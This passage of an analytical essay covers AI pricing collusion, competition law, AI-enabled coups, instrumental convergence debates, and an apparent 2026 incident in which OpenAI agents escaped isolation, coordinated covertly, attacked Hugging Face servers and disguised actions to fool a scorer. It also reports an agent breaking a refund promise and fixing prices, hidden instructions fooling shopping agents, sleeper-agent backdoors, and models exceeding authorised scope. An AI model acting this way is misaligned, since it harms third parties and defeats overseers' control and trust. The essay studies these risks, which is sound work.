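| One with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

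These results suggest that tacit collusion may be uncommon where many different sellers compete. But Lee found that it can survive among four sellers, depending on the model. He used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with as little reasoning as possible. Markets of four Claude sellers had a profit index of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none of the monopoly gain, because their prices drifted above the level a monopolist would choose. Overall, markets with a mix of models did not differ significantly from markets with a single model, although the market with one seller of each kind was less collusive than average.

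In the mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices and did the most to push prices up, but Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less. Similarly, when Fish and colleagues earlier paired an agent given one of their two sets of instructions with an agent given the other, the agent that charged less made more money.

It is unclear whether telling a model not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that such an instruction changed their agents' behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of how to govern collusion between language models, compared a written ban with outside enforcement, and by Lee's account only enforcement reduced collusion. Both findings may be right, since the markets differed, but a company that relies on such an instruction should test whether it has any effect.

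### Agreement, parallel conduct and RealPage

Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements between rivals to raise prices, but not high prices in themselves. If two petrol stations watch each other's prices and independently decide not to cut their own, lawyers call it parallel conduct, and it is generally legal. This is partly because courts find it hard to tell collusion from ordinary responses to the same costs. They would also find it hard to order a station owner to ignore the price across the road.

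People who agree to fix prices can be prosecuted even if software carries out the agreement. In 2015 a seller of posters on Amazon pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with rivals using pricing software. But if companies adopt separate programs that arrive at high prices by themselves, there may be no agreement to prosecute. Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting such software independently would not break the law in most jurisdictions.

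Cases in which rivals share one supplier fall between these two. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in 2024, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to help them all charge more. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a court-appointed monitor and agreed not to use competing landlords' current confidential data when recommending rents. It could still train its models on confidential data at least a year old.

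The settlement established what RealPage may do, but no court decided whether its original product was illegal. In a separate case in August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had each licensed the same pricing software. It held that buying the same product independently did not illegally restrain trade. By then, the claim no longer rested on the software pooling the hotels' confidential data. For now, competitors in the United States face much more legal risk from sharing data than from using the same software.

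Keppo and colleagues think their experiment on unequal data supports the government's reasoning about RealPage. The support is only indirect, because they gave one of two sellers less data than the other, whereas the settlement restricts what data the software can use for every landlord.

Some economists want legality to depend on how a pricing program responds to its rivals rather than on whether the companies communicated. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a company's pricing program and run it in a simulated version of the market, which they could never do with a human manager. The same test would work for a language model, but the authorities would need its exact instructions because small changes in wording affect prices. They would also have to decide which sellers to blame, and if Lee's results hold in real markets, a rule that punishes whichever seller raised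 its price first could spare the sellers that profited most.

Fish and colleagues report that in May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". The warning makes companies responsible for understanding their software, but it does not make tacit collusion illegal.

### When buyers use AI agents too

In an AI-mediated market, AI systems make or filter a large share of buyers' and sellers' decisions. Microsoft researchers simulated one in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), with 100 AI agents shopping for customers and 300 selling for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Instructions hidden in a seller's message also fooled some models into sending all their payments to dishonest businesses.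 No real money changed hands, but if it had, customers and good businesses that answered slowly would have suffered.

In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop selling real goods in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, in a trial called Project Vend. Employees talked Claude into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. The owner bore the loss, and could see it in the accounts and end the trial. In a second phase, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money.

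In a later trial, Project Deal, Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees and made 186 deals. In parallel versions of the market, people with a more capable model got better deals, but those with a weaker one did not seem to notice. A customer can complain about a bad deal only if she knows she could have had a better one. The employees volunteered and the sums were small, so the size of the gap may differ in other markets.

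A shopping agent's biases can also help both sellers and platforms. *Institutional AI* describes research by Affonso (2026) on what he calls "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that exploit these biases. For example, the platform might list an expensive product first because agents tend to choose the first item, while the seller fills the product's description with words that agents overrate. The platform and the seller each gain from what the other does, even though they have no agreement, and the customer pays too much.

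Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs that simulated a contest between vending-machine businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and it contacted its competitors and arranged common prices. The price arrangement was an agreement rather than tacit collusion, even though no person had proposed it, and a law against price-fixing could at least prohibit such an agreement.

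### What it would cost to switch the software off

Prices can rise without anyone having lost control. Suppose the two petrol stations in a small town each earn 28 a day with pricing software and would earn 20 without it. Either owner can go back to setting prices by hand at any time. If both stations' profits then fell to 20, as Assad and colleagues' finding would suggest, the owner who switched would lose 8 a day. Nobody has tested this by making a station give up its software, but such a loss would give the owner a reason to keep the software while leaving them able to stop using it.

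The town's drivers used to influence the price by going to whichever station was cheaper. They have less influence when each station immediately matches the other's cuts. The government can still restore some of it without proving that the stations had an agreement. Austria, for instance, has for years allowed petrol stations to raise prices only once a day. The drivers' loss of influence is small, reversible and limited to one product, far short of people losing their economic influence across a whole society.

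Software would become much harder to switch off if people could not act in time. In August 2012, a software error at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market and lost the company about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. Its staff had the authority to stop the program, but they did not find the fault quickly enough, and the company needed a rescue within days. Speed threatens control when damage grows faster than people can understand it, which is not the case when a petrol station overcharges for an hour.

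Rivals' choices can make an off switch expensive to use, even for a company that notices every problem. If customers' agents favour the first offer, as they did in *Magentic Marketplace*, a furniture shop whose staff answer within an hour may never make a sale, however good its furniture is. The owner would lose those customers if she switched off her selling agent. She might then have to close, which is more serious than the petrol station's loss of 8 a day. She would not face this problem if most buyers still chose for themselves.

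A company may also forget how to do the work, as with the accountants whom employers stopped training. According to developers of pricing software cited by Clark and Ershov, most of their customers let the programs run without human intervention. After ten years of this, a manager who switched the program off might not know how to price 50,000 products. No study of pricing has yet measured how quickly companies lose this skill.

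The supplier matters most when a customer wants to switch to different software rather than stop using it. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage had about 80% of the American market for rent-setting software. A landlord who distrusted RealPage could still set rents by hand, but had few similar products to choose from. If a supplier also handles orders, payments and stock, a customer who leaves has to replace all of these at once.

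These problems can add up. A food wholesaler, for example, might have customers whose agents place orders overnight, no pricing staff left, and a single supplier that also runs its stock system. The owner has formal control over the software and can switch it off at any time, but she could lose the business if she does. By morning her customers will have bought from someone else, and she may have nobody who can work out what to charge the next ones.

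## What deliberate power-seeking looks like, in people and in AI systems

The food wholesaler could lose her business to her own software even though nobody wants that to happen. A deliberate plan to take it from her would require a goal, a model of the obstacles, and means chosen with both in mind. Suppose the supplier of her stock system wants to own her company. He knows she can leave him as long as she has people who can set prices, so he sells her pricing software at a loss until she has dismissed them, and then raises his fee. If she keeps her staff, he looks for another way to make her depend on him.

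A person who deliberately seeks power needs a model of the obstacles, even if it is wrong. Without one, he can wish for power but can't plan how to get it. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated had no such model. They kept prices high using a table of profit estimates, without working out what a rival was likely to do or why. An AI agent that writes down what stands in its way and chooses its next step accordingly is planning in this sense, whether or not it wants anything.

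### Coups with fewer accomplices

In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing German official, took over Berlin with a brigade of irregular soldiers while the elected government fled. Senior civil servants would not carry out his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike stopped the trains. Kapp had enough troops to seize the ministries but not enough people to run them, and he gave up after four days.

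Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of those soldiers and officials. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12%. Twenty copies of one AI system would probably all give the same answer, so if the system has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 cooperate is close to 90%. For the same reason, a system that reliably refuses unlawful orders would deprive the plotter of the whole workforce at once.

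A leader could openly demand loyalty. He might buy the army and civil service AI systems that obey him even when his orders are illegal, and defend this as an ordinary chain of command. Officials and legislators could at least see what he was doing and object before the systems were in place.

Davidson and his co-authors also consider hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers, could train a model that seems neutral but serves them when it matters. A government that bought the model would unknowingly install a system loyal to them, and if the model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Part of this is already possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But a response to a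 trigger is much simpler than a loyalty that guides a model's decisions in situations its makers never foresaw.

Exclusive access is the remaining danger in their analysis. The leaders of a company or a government project might control AI far more capable than anyone else's for some months, and set many copies to work on strategy, hacking or weapons. Since the system would have no other users, they would not need to deceive any.

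Nobody has carried out a coup in any of these ways, and software alone cannot detain legislators. But a plotter may not need to replace every soldier. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win. A plotter who controls a modest number of machines might therefore succeed by convincing human soldiers that everyone else has already given in.

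### Why different goals call for the same means

Money and continued operation help with almost any goal. For example, an AI agent that manages a hospital's blood supply can do more with a larger budget, and it can't do anything if someone switches it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem. They model the world as a set of states, each with a reward, that an agent can move between. They define the agent's power in a state roughly as how well it could do from there if it acted perfectly, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever and can expect a reward of ½. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay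 there can expect ⅔, so it has more power.

Suppose an agent that cares only about the long run can end up switched off, in a workshop or in a library, and these outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being switched off is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, so the agent does best by staying on in the other four. If it had 99 places to settle instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one case in 100. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments with certain symmetries, where at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the choice that leaves more options open as favour its alternative. The result does not require the rewards to be random, or the agent to fear death or resemble a person.

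The theorem assumes that the agent acts perfectly in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely act perfectly, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also acknowledge that developers try to choose good rewards, whereas the theorem counts every arrangement of rewards equally. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

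### Objections to the theorem

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tests the counting argument with an imagined environment, Dreamland. An engineer replaces the single switched-off state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Because Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, the theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour entering it. If real agents would enter, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. But if they would stay out, because counting sheep for ever is much the same as being switched off, then we can learn little about what agents will do from the number of states.

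The theorem also covers many arrangements of an agent's rewards, but the agent acts on only one. The theorem would predict the agent's behaviour only if training were about as likely to produce one arrangement as another, which nobody has shown. It more strongly supports the claim that developers need to give a system fairly specific goals if they want it to accept shutdown than the claim that they will fail to do so.

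In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often cannot say which option gives it more power. For example, a laboratory is more useful than a newspaper to an agent that wants to cure a disease, but less useful to one that wants to win an election. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because an agent that controls both the laboratory and the newspaper does not have to choose between them.

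Thorstad's broader objection is that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it, and may pursue it without doing whatever it takes to get it. He could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI threatens humanity's future, we would need a reason to think that many systems would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to achieve their goals. A system that cares slightly too much about green tea is misaligned, but that does not make it dangerous.

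### Carlsmith's six claims

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known version of the full argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
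| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, Carlsmith's estimates give about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Thorstad criticizes the claims about alignment and power-seeking. If misaligned systems had only a 10% chance of seeking power in high-impact ways, the 5% total would fall below 1%. But a long chain of estimates can make a risk look too small, because errors compound. Raising the last estimate to 100% and each of the others by ten percentage points gives about 13%.

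People who think alignment is difficult often point to systems that learned the wrong goal. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He replies that such examples come from very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the wrong answer in a conversation, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent will do when it has tools and a task it cannot complete without doing something wrong.

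### Whether powerful AI means powerless people

AI systems gaining a great deal of power does not necessarily mean that people lose theirs. Bales points out that assuming it does can confuse the power to do things with power over other people. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains the power to do many things, and so do her patients, whereas illegitimate power over other people always comes at their expense. Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to want the power to do things, so a further argument has to explain why they would get it by controlling people or depriving them of something.

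Bales considers two ways this could happen. An AI system might seek control over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering with it, or it might take land, energy or money that they need. In both cases the danger depends heavily on how broad the system's goal is. A system that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might always find a use for more resources, while one that has to give advice on a single share purchase within the next minute has little use for a country's farmland.

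Control over people's labour also makes sense only for a system of middling ability. A weak system could not get such control, and an extremely capable one might have nothing to gain or fear from human workers. Bales thinks it is an open question whether any system would fall in between. A system that only wanted people's resources would not need to be in this middle range, since it could take them whether or not the owners were useful or dangerous.

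An AI system seeking power might prefer trade to force, because people would retaliate against force, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Bales notes that trade could still give the system economic leverage. People might then lose influence without an attack, through the kind of dependence that Block and Lindblom described.

He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue unlimited goals, but that the arguments for expecting such systems are speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

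### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence from a real incident comes from July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

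METR found that the agents' attack seemed primarily motivated by a wish to learn how the automated scorer worked. They did not need to steal the answers, because within hours of first making contact they had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. However, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers and to disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up that check, but the agents still had a goal, a belief about what stood in the way, and means that they chose to get around it.

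The agents sought power as a means to other goals, mainly a passing score. Without authorization, they gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. The evidence does not show that they sought power for its own sake or aimed to control human institutions.

Narrow pursuit of a task does not explain everything the agents did. Many helped others when this did nothing for their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that could have ruined their chances, and several crashed or ended their own runs, so they were not all simply protecting themselves. Some of the volunteers had little to lose, since they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but METR also found a general inclination to help "peers". An agent's willingness to end its own run is not very reassuring, because a group can keep pursuing a goal after some of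 its members have stopped.

The agents' reasoning also weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. METR reports that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in. Attacking a company's servers is still very far from permanently disempowering humanity, so the incident does not establish the stronger claim that Thorstad disputes.

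Poor containment made the attack possible. The agents could find each other through a shared internal service, and they could reach the internet. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what the agents were inclined to do given the chance.

In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents disguised some of their actions as other actions. The disguised actions that METR noticed were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people, though people would have read the same records. METR could not rule out having missed larger deceptions.

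The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models to analyse the transcripts, though they describe these models as often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Their claims about motives come largely from the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, which may leave out some causes of the agents' actions.

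Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives a more alarming interpretation in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, the incident feels to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems that monitor them. A commenter on her post suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found communication and concealment useful.

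The two readings are closer than they look. Instrumental convergence is the idea that trying very hard to complete a task can lead an agent to seek power, so an ordinary goal would not make the behaviour harmless. Cotra's forecast, however, would require agents to pursue a shared aim for months and hide it from people, which goes beyond what happened in this incident. She says that these agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky.

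### Tests of later models

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were simulated, so poor containment cannot explain the result.

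The figures show that the model will exceed its instructions, but not why. An agent that breaks into a supplier's computers because that is the quickest way to finish its task is still only pursuing the task, even if it gains power along the way. Evidence that it kept or extended its access after that stopped being useful for the task would suggest deliberate power-seeking. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% also does not prove that the newer model attempts attacks more often, since the older one may have tried just as often and failed more.

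In September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Internal tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Like the pauses in training that summer, the decision shows that the company took such behaviour seriously enough to disrupt its own plans. This case is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence about power-seeking, because a model can exceed its authority without seeking control, for example by misunderstanding its permissions or taking a shortcut.

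### Plans that use an opening

A deliberate seizure of power can succeed because of earlier changes that were made for other reasons. Suppose a government's agencies replace most of their officials with AI over ten years, each under pressure to cut costs. A new head of government then decides to ignore an election result. When Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin in 1920, he needed thousands of civil servants to obey him, but this leader needs only the authority to change the AI systems' instructions. His plot might take a week, and the managers who replaced the officials would not have been involved in it.

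An AI system with aims of its own could use the same opening. In Cotra's takeover scenario, an AI company hands more and more of its work to agents, and governments and armies come to depend on them. Bales counts people's voluntary transfer of power to AI systems among the most important claims in the case for radical disempowerment. The more control people have already given away, the less capable or cunning a system has to be to take the rest.

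In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a person who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotter has to trust AI systems to carry out the seizure and cannot easily use people to control them during it. If he has removed every official who might refuse his orders, those officials can no longer warn him that the AI systems have stopped following his orders.

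Planners can create the pressure to automate as well as wait for it. A finance minister who wants a civil service that cannot refuse orders might cut agencies' budgets to make them automate. To the head of a benefits agency, these cuts would look like ordinary cost-saving.

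## How to tell structure from a plan, and what each calls for

The head of the benefits agency would learn little by asking the finance minister why he keeps cutting her budget. He would say he wants to save money, whether or not he also wants a civil service that cannot refuse his orders. She has to look at who else behaves the same way, what happens when something obstructs the cuts, and what people knew. It makes sense to start with the questions she can answer from public information, because the later ones may require private records.

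### Would someone else have done the same?

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out their steps. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and he catches up. Different people may lead along the way, but the group still arrives. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, adds that roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain such a process better than particular people or companies do.

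Critch applies the idea to an imagined economy of automated companies. In one version, the companies automate their managers first, and in another they start with their engineers. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers. People lose control of the economy in every version, because companies that automate less fall behind.

An investigator can test whether structure or a plan is the cause by looking at what happened when one person replaced another. If an agency kept automating under four heads who disagreed about most things, the cause is probably something about the job, perhaps its budget. If the automation stopped when one of them left, that person's aims deserve a closer look.

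An action may be deliberate even if anyone in the same position would have done the same. Any healthy bank that earned most of its money abroad might have refused the British rescue in 2008, but HSBC's managers still chose to. Similarly, a minister who wants obedient agencies may have appointed all four heads. It is also risky to infer from theory alone what anyone in a position would have done. A commenter on Critch's essay objects that Critch assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change, although large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may resist.

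### Do actors with no contact behave in the same way?

If agencies in ten countries have dismissed their claims officers without consulting one another, a secret agreement between them is an unlikely explanation. Comparing agencies is most useful when some are beyond the suspected planner's reach. The finance minister can cut the budget of every agency in his own country but not those of agencies abroad, so the domestic agencies might all automate because of him without ever speaking to each other.

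But actors can resemble each other without a shared pressure, because some copy what they read about and others use the same supplier. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that AI agents built on one model can all fail at the same time, and that someone monitoring them may mistake this for agreement. If ten agencies use the same model and all wrongly refuse the same kind of claim, an investigator has closer to one observation than ten.

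### Does the result come back by another route?

Suppose parliament bans agencies from letting software refuse claims. If refusals fall and stay down, the software was probably the main cause. If they soon return to their old level, something is still causing them.

Critch attributes this kind of persistence to a "control loop", meaning feedback that keeps a process going. For example, competition still rewards faster production after a government has blocked one way of achieving it. But a person with a plan will also look for another way, so the return of the refusals is mainly evidence that they weren't a simple mistake, and does little to show whether structure or a plan caused them.

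How they return may help more. Agencies that are short of money will probably respond in different ways. One might have its staff approve the software's refusals in bulk, another might make its form longer, and a third might hire people instead. If every agency receives the same new contract in the same month, and somebody drafted it before the law passed, the investigator should find out who wrote it. There could still be an innocent explanation, since agencies often take advice from the same lawyers.

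### Is anyone hiding something?

People who conceal what they are doing usually know that somebody would object. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) considers whether AI agents concealed their actions in the incidents it covers. Its examples of concealment include lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing methods that reduce the risk of getting caught.

People also hide things because they are embarrassed, afraid of a lawsuit or protecting a trade secret. Mark Withnell hid Robodebt's use of averaging from officials in another department, but the anti-corruption inquiry's findings concern a savings proposal with a legal problem, not a bid for power. So it matters what someone hid and from whom. A software supplier has an ordinary reason to hide his costs from his rivals, but a much worse one for hiding from a customer that she will be unable to leave.

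The absence of concealment is only weak evidence against a plan, since a leader can demand obedient AI systems openly.

### Did anyone foresee it, and could they have stopped it?

People often foresee things they neither intend nor can prevent. But if a minister received a forecast of the harm and had the authority to stop it, letting it continue was a decision. Investigators can find evidence of this in minutes, warnings and budgets, and can learn more from it about who is responsible than about how the process started.

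Hindsight makes a disaster look easier to foresee than it was. One alert in the log stands out afterward, although the staff may have seen a thousand like it that came to nothing. To judge whether they should have acted, an investigator has to look at those other alerts too.

### Why it is not enough to ask who benefits

Somebody gains from almost any change, planned or not, as umbrella sellers gain from rain. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a change was planned, and that somebody would profit in 95% of planned cases and 90% of unplanned ones. Finding someone who profited should raise her estimate only to about 21%.

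Asking who gained also misses planners who failed, such as a person who plots to take over a company and loses his money. A list of those who gained is still a reasonable place to start looking for suspects. Better evidence would be that one of them prepared for the change before others could have expected it, for example by buying shares in the only company that could supply the new software.

### An illustrative calculation

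The food wholesaler has lost her pricing staff, and an investigator wants to know whether her software supplier planned this to trap her. The numbers in this example are made up to show how the evidence combines.

The investigator starts by putting the chance of a plan at 20%. She then finds that wholesalers who use other suppliers and have no contact with this one have also lost their pricing staff. She would expect this 90% of the time if competition is the cause, but only 30% of the time if the supplier had a plan, since his plan would give nobody else a reason to dismiss staff. She then discovers that he deleted messages about the wholesaler's staff. She would expect such concealment in 60% of cases with a plan and 5% of cases without one.

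It is easiest to follow the arithmetic by imagining 1,000 such cases.

| | Cases with a plan | Cases without a plan | Chance of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Unconnected companies show the same pattern | 60 | 720 | 8% |
| The supplier concealed something | 36 | 36 | 50% |

The deleted messages raise the chance of a plan so much because concealment is 12 times as common in cases with a plan as in cases without one. If she had searched just as thoroughly and found no concealment, the chance would have fallen from 8% to about 3%.

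The calculation assumes that the two findings are independent once we know whether there was a plan. This means that among the cases without a plan, concealment must be equally common whether or not other companies show the pattern, and the same must hold among the cases with a plan. This assumption could easily be false. If the whole industry is losing its pricing staff, newspapers may start asking questions, and innocent suppliers may delete messages out of fear. If 20% of them do so instead of 5%, 144 cases without a plan would remain beside the 36 with one, and the chance of a plan would be 20%, the same as at the start.

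An investigator must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A deleted message and an email telling an assistant to delete it are evidence of one act of concealment. "No plan" has to mean that nobody deliberately brought the result about. If the supplier took advantage of existing competition, the case belongs in the column for cases with a plan.

### Prices that rise together

The petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software look like a structural case. Simulated sellers reached high prices without being told to collude and without contacting each other, so high prices do not seem to require an agreement or a particular kind of owner. But real stations in the same town may have bought the same software.

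American rents may soon provide evidence about what happens when one route to high prices is blocked, because RealPage has agreed to stop using competing landlords' current confidential data. If rents stay as high relative to landlords' costs, either the data never mattered much or the software is producing the same prices another way.

German stations have to disclose their prices, so owners can hide little except messages to each other or instructions to the software's designers. Without evidence of these, structure is the better explanation. But if an owner tests the software, sees that it stops her rival from gaining customers by cutting prices, and keeps it for that reason, she is now deliberately using it to hold prices up. This is true even if the price stays the same, she has never spoken to the rival, and she has broken no law.

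### A weaker safety pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic deliberately dropped its unconditional promise to pause, but that doesn't show whether competition pushed the company to do so or it had some further aim.

Critch calls a race to the bottom on safety standards an agent-agnostic process, because any company that tries to keep its standards falls behind. There is some evidence that other companies in Anthropic's position would do the same. In April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But the two companies read each other's policies and hire each other's staff, so one may have copied the other.

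Anthropic published the new policy along with its reasons, which counts against a hidden plan. Amodei has also asked Congress to legislate on the pace of development, whereas a company that merely wanted to escape its commitments might oppose laws that would impose similar ones. His request is modest evidence, because Anthropic has not yet had to obey such a law.

Competition does not fully excuse the decision, though. In November Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals, which suggests it had some room to act alone. The best reading is that it made a deliberate choice under structural pressure. There is no good evidence that it wanted safety standards to fall across the industry.

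### The Hugging Face attack

In the Hugging Face case, an investigator has to judge the AI agents separately from the people who ran them. The agents' reasoning about the scorer shows that they were acting on a plan, but no single agent seems to have been essential, and the process depended little on which ones took part. METR reports that the agent that started the main message board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. That second agent became an important coordinator, but Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that it issued only about 10% of the assignments on the board.

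Agents that had no contact with this group have behaved in similar ways. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that agents left on an old German-language wiki while sharing answers to a research task. Its investigators believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But the wiki agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, so similar training could explain the resemblance. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions better evidence, which is METR's record of dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Together these sources suggest that the cause is how companies now train and test agents, not one unusual group.

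In early July, OpenAI took offline and rebuilt the internal service that the agents had been using to leave messages. Shivam reports that the agents soon found another way to use it, which makes an accident very unlikely.

They also tried to alter records of what they had done. Their deception seemed aimed mostly at the automated scorer, but the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators' admission that they were not confident they would have noticed if the model had lied to them. Finding no concealment should count for less when the model used to search for it is itself under investigation.

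A human plan is much less likely. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know the attack was happening. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, OpenAI's account refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI has an interest in denying a plan, but it is hard to see what it could have hoped to gain from the attack.

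OpenAI's position is weakest on foresight. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised another alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

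The staff could have stopped the evaluation, and they knew that agents were getting around their restrictions. The alerts do not show that the staff foresaw an attack on another company, so carelessness is a better description than intent. The Next Web adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, so OpenAI had unintentionally encouraged the kind of behaviour that its monitoring was supposed to catch. An investigator would need internal messages to find out whether fear of falling behind made staff reluctant to stop. METR could not pursue this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards.

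### Responsibility when nobody planned it

The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that people can be responsible for a structural harm, although those who call a harm structural often conclude that nobody is. Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance. Sandy may become homeless, although everyone she has dealt with has obeyed the law and some have been kind to her.

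Iris Young called the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. Under it, the person responsible is whoever caused the harm and has no good excuse. She thought this was right for a landlord who cheats a tenant, but that it could not explain what people owe to Sandy. Under her alternative, the social connection model, everyone who contributes to an unjust process by taking part in it shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and does not imply guilt, and people can meet it only by acting together.

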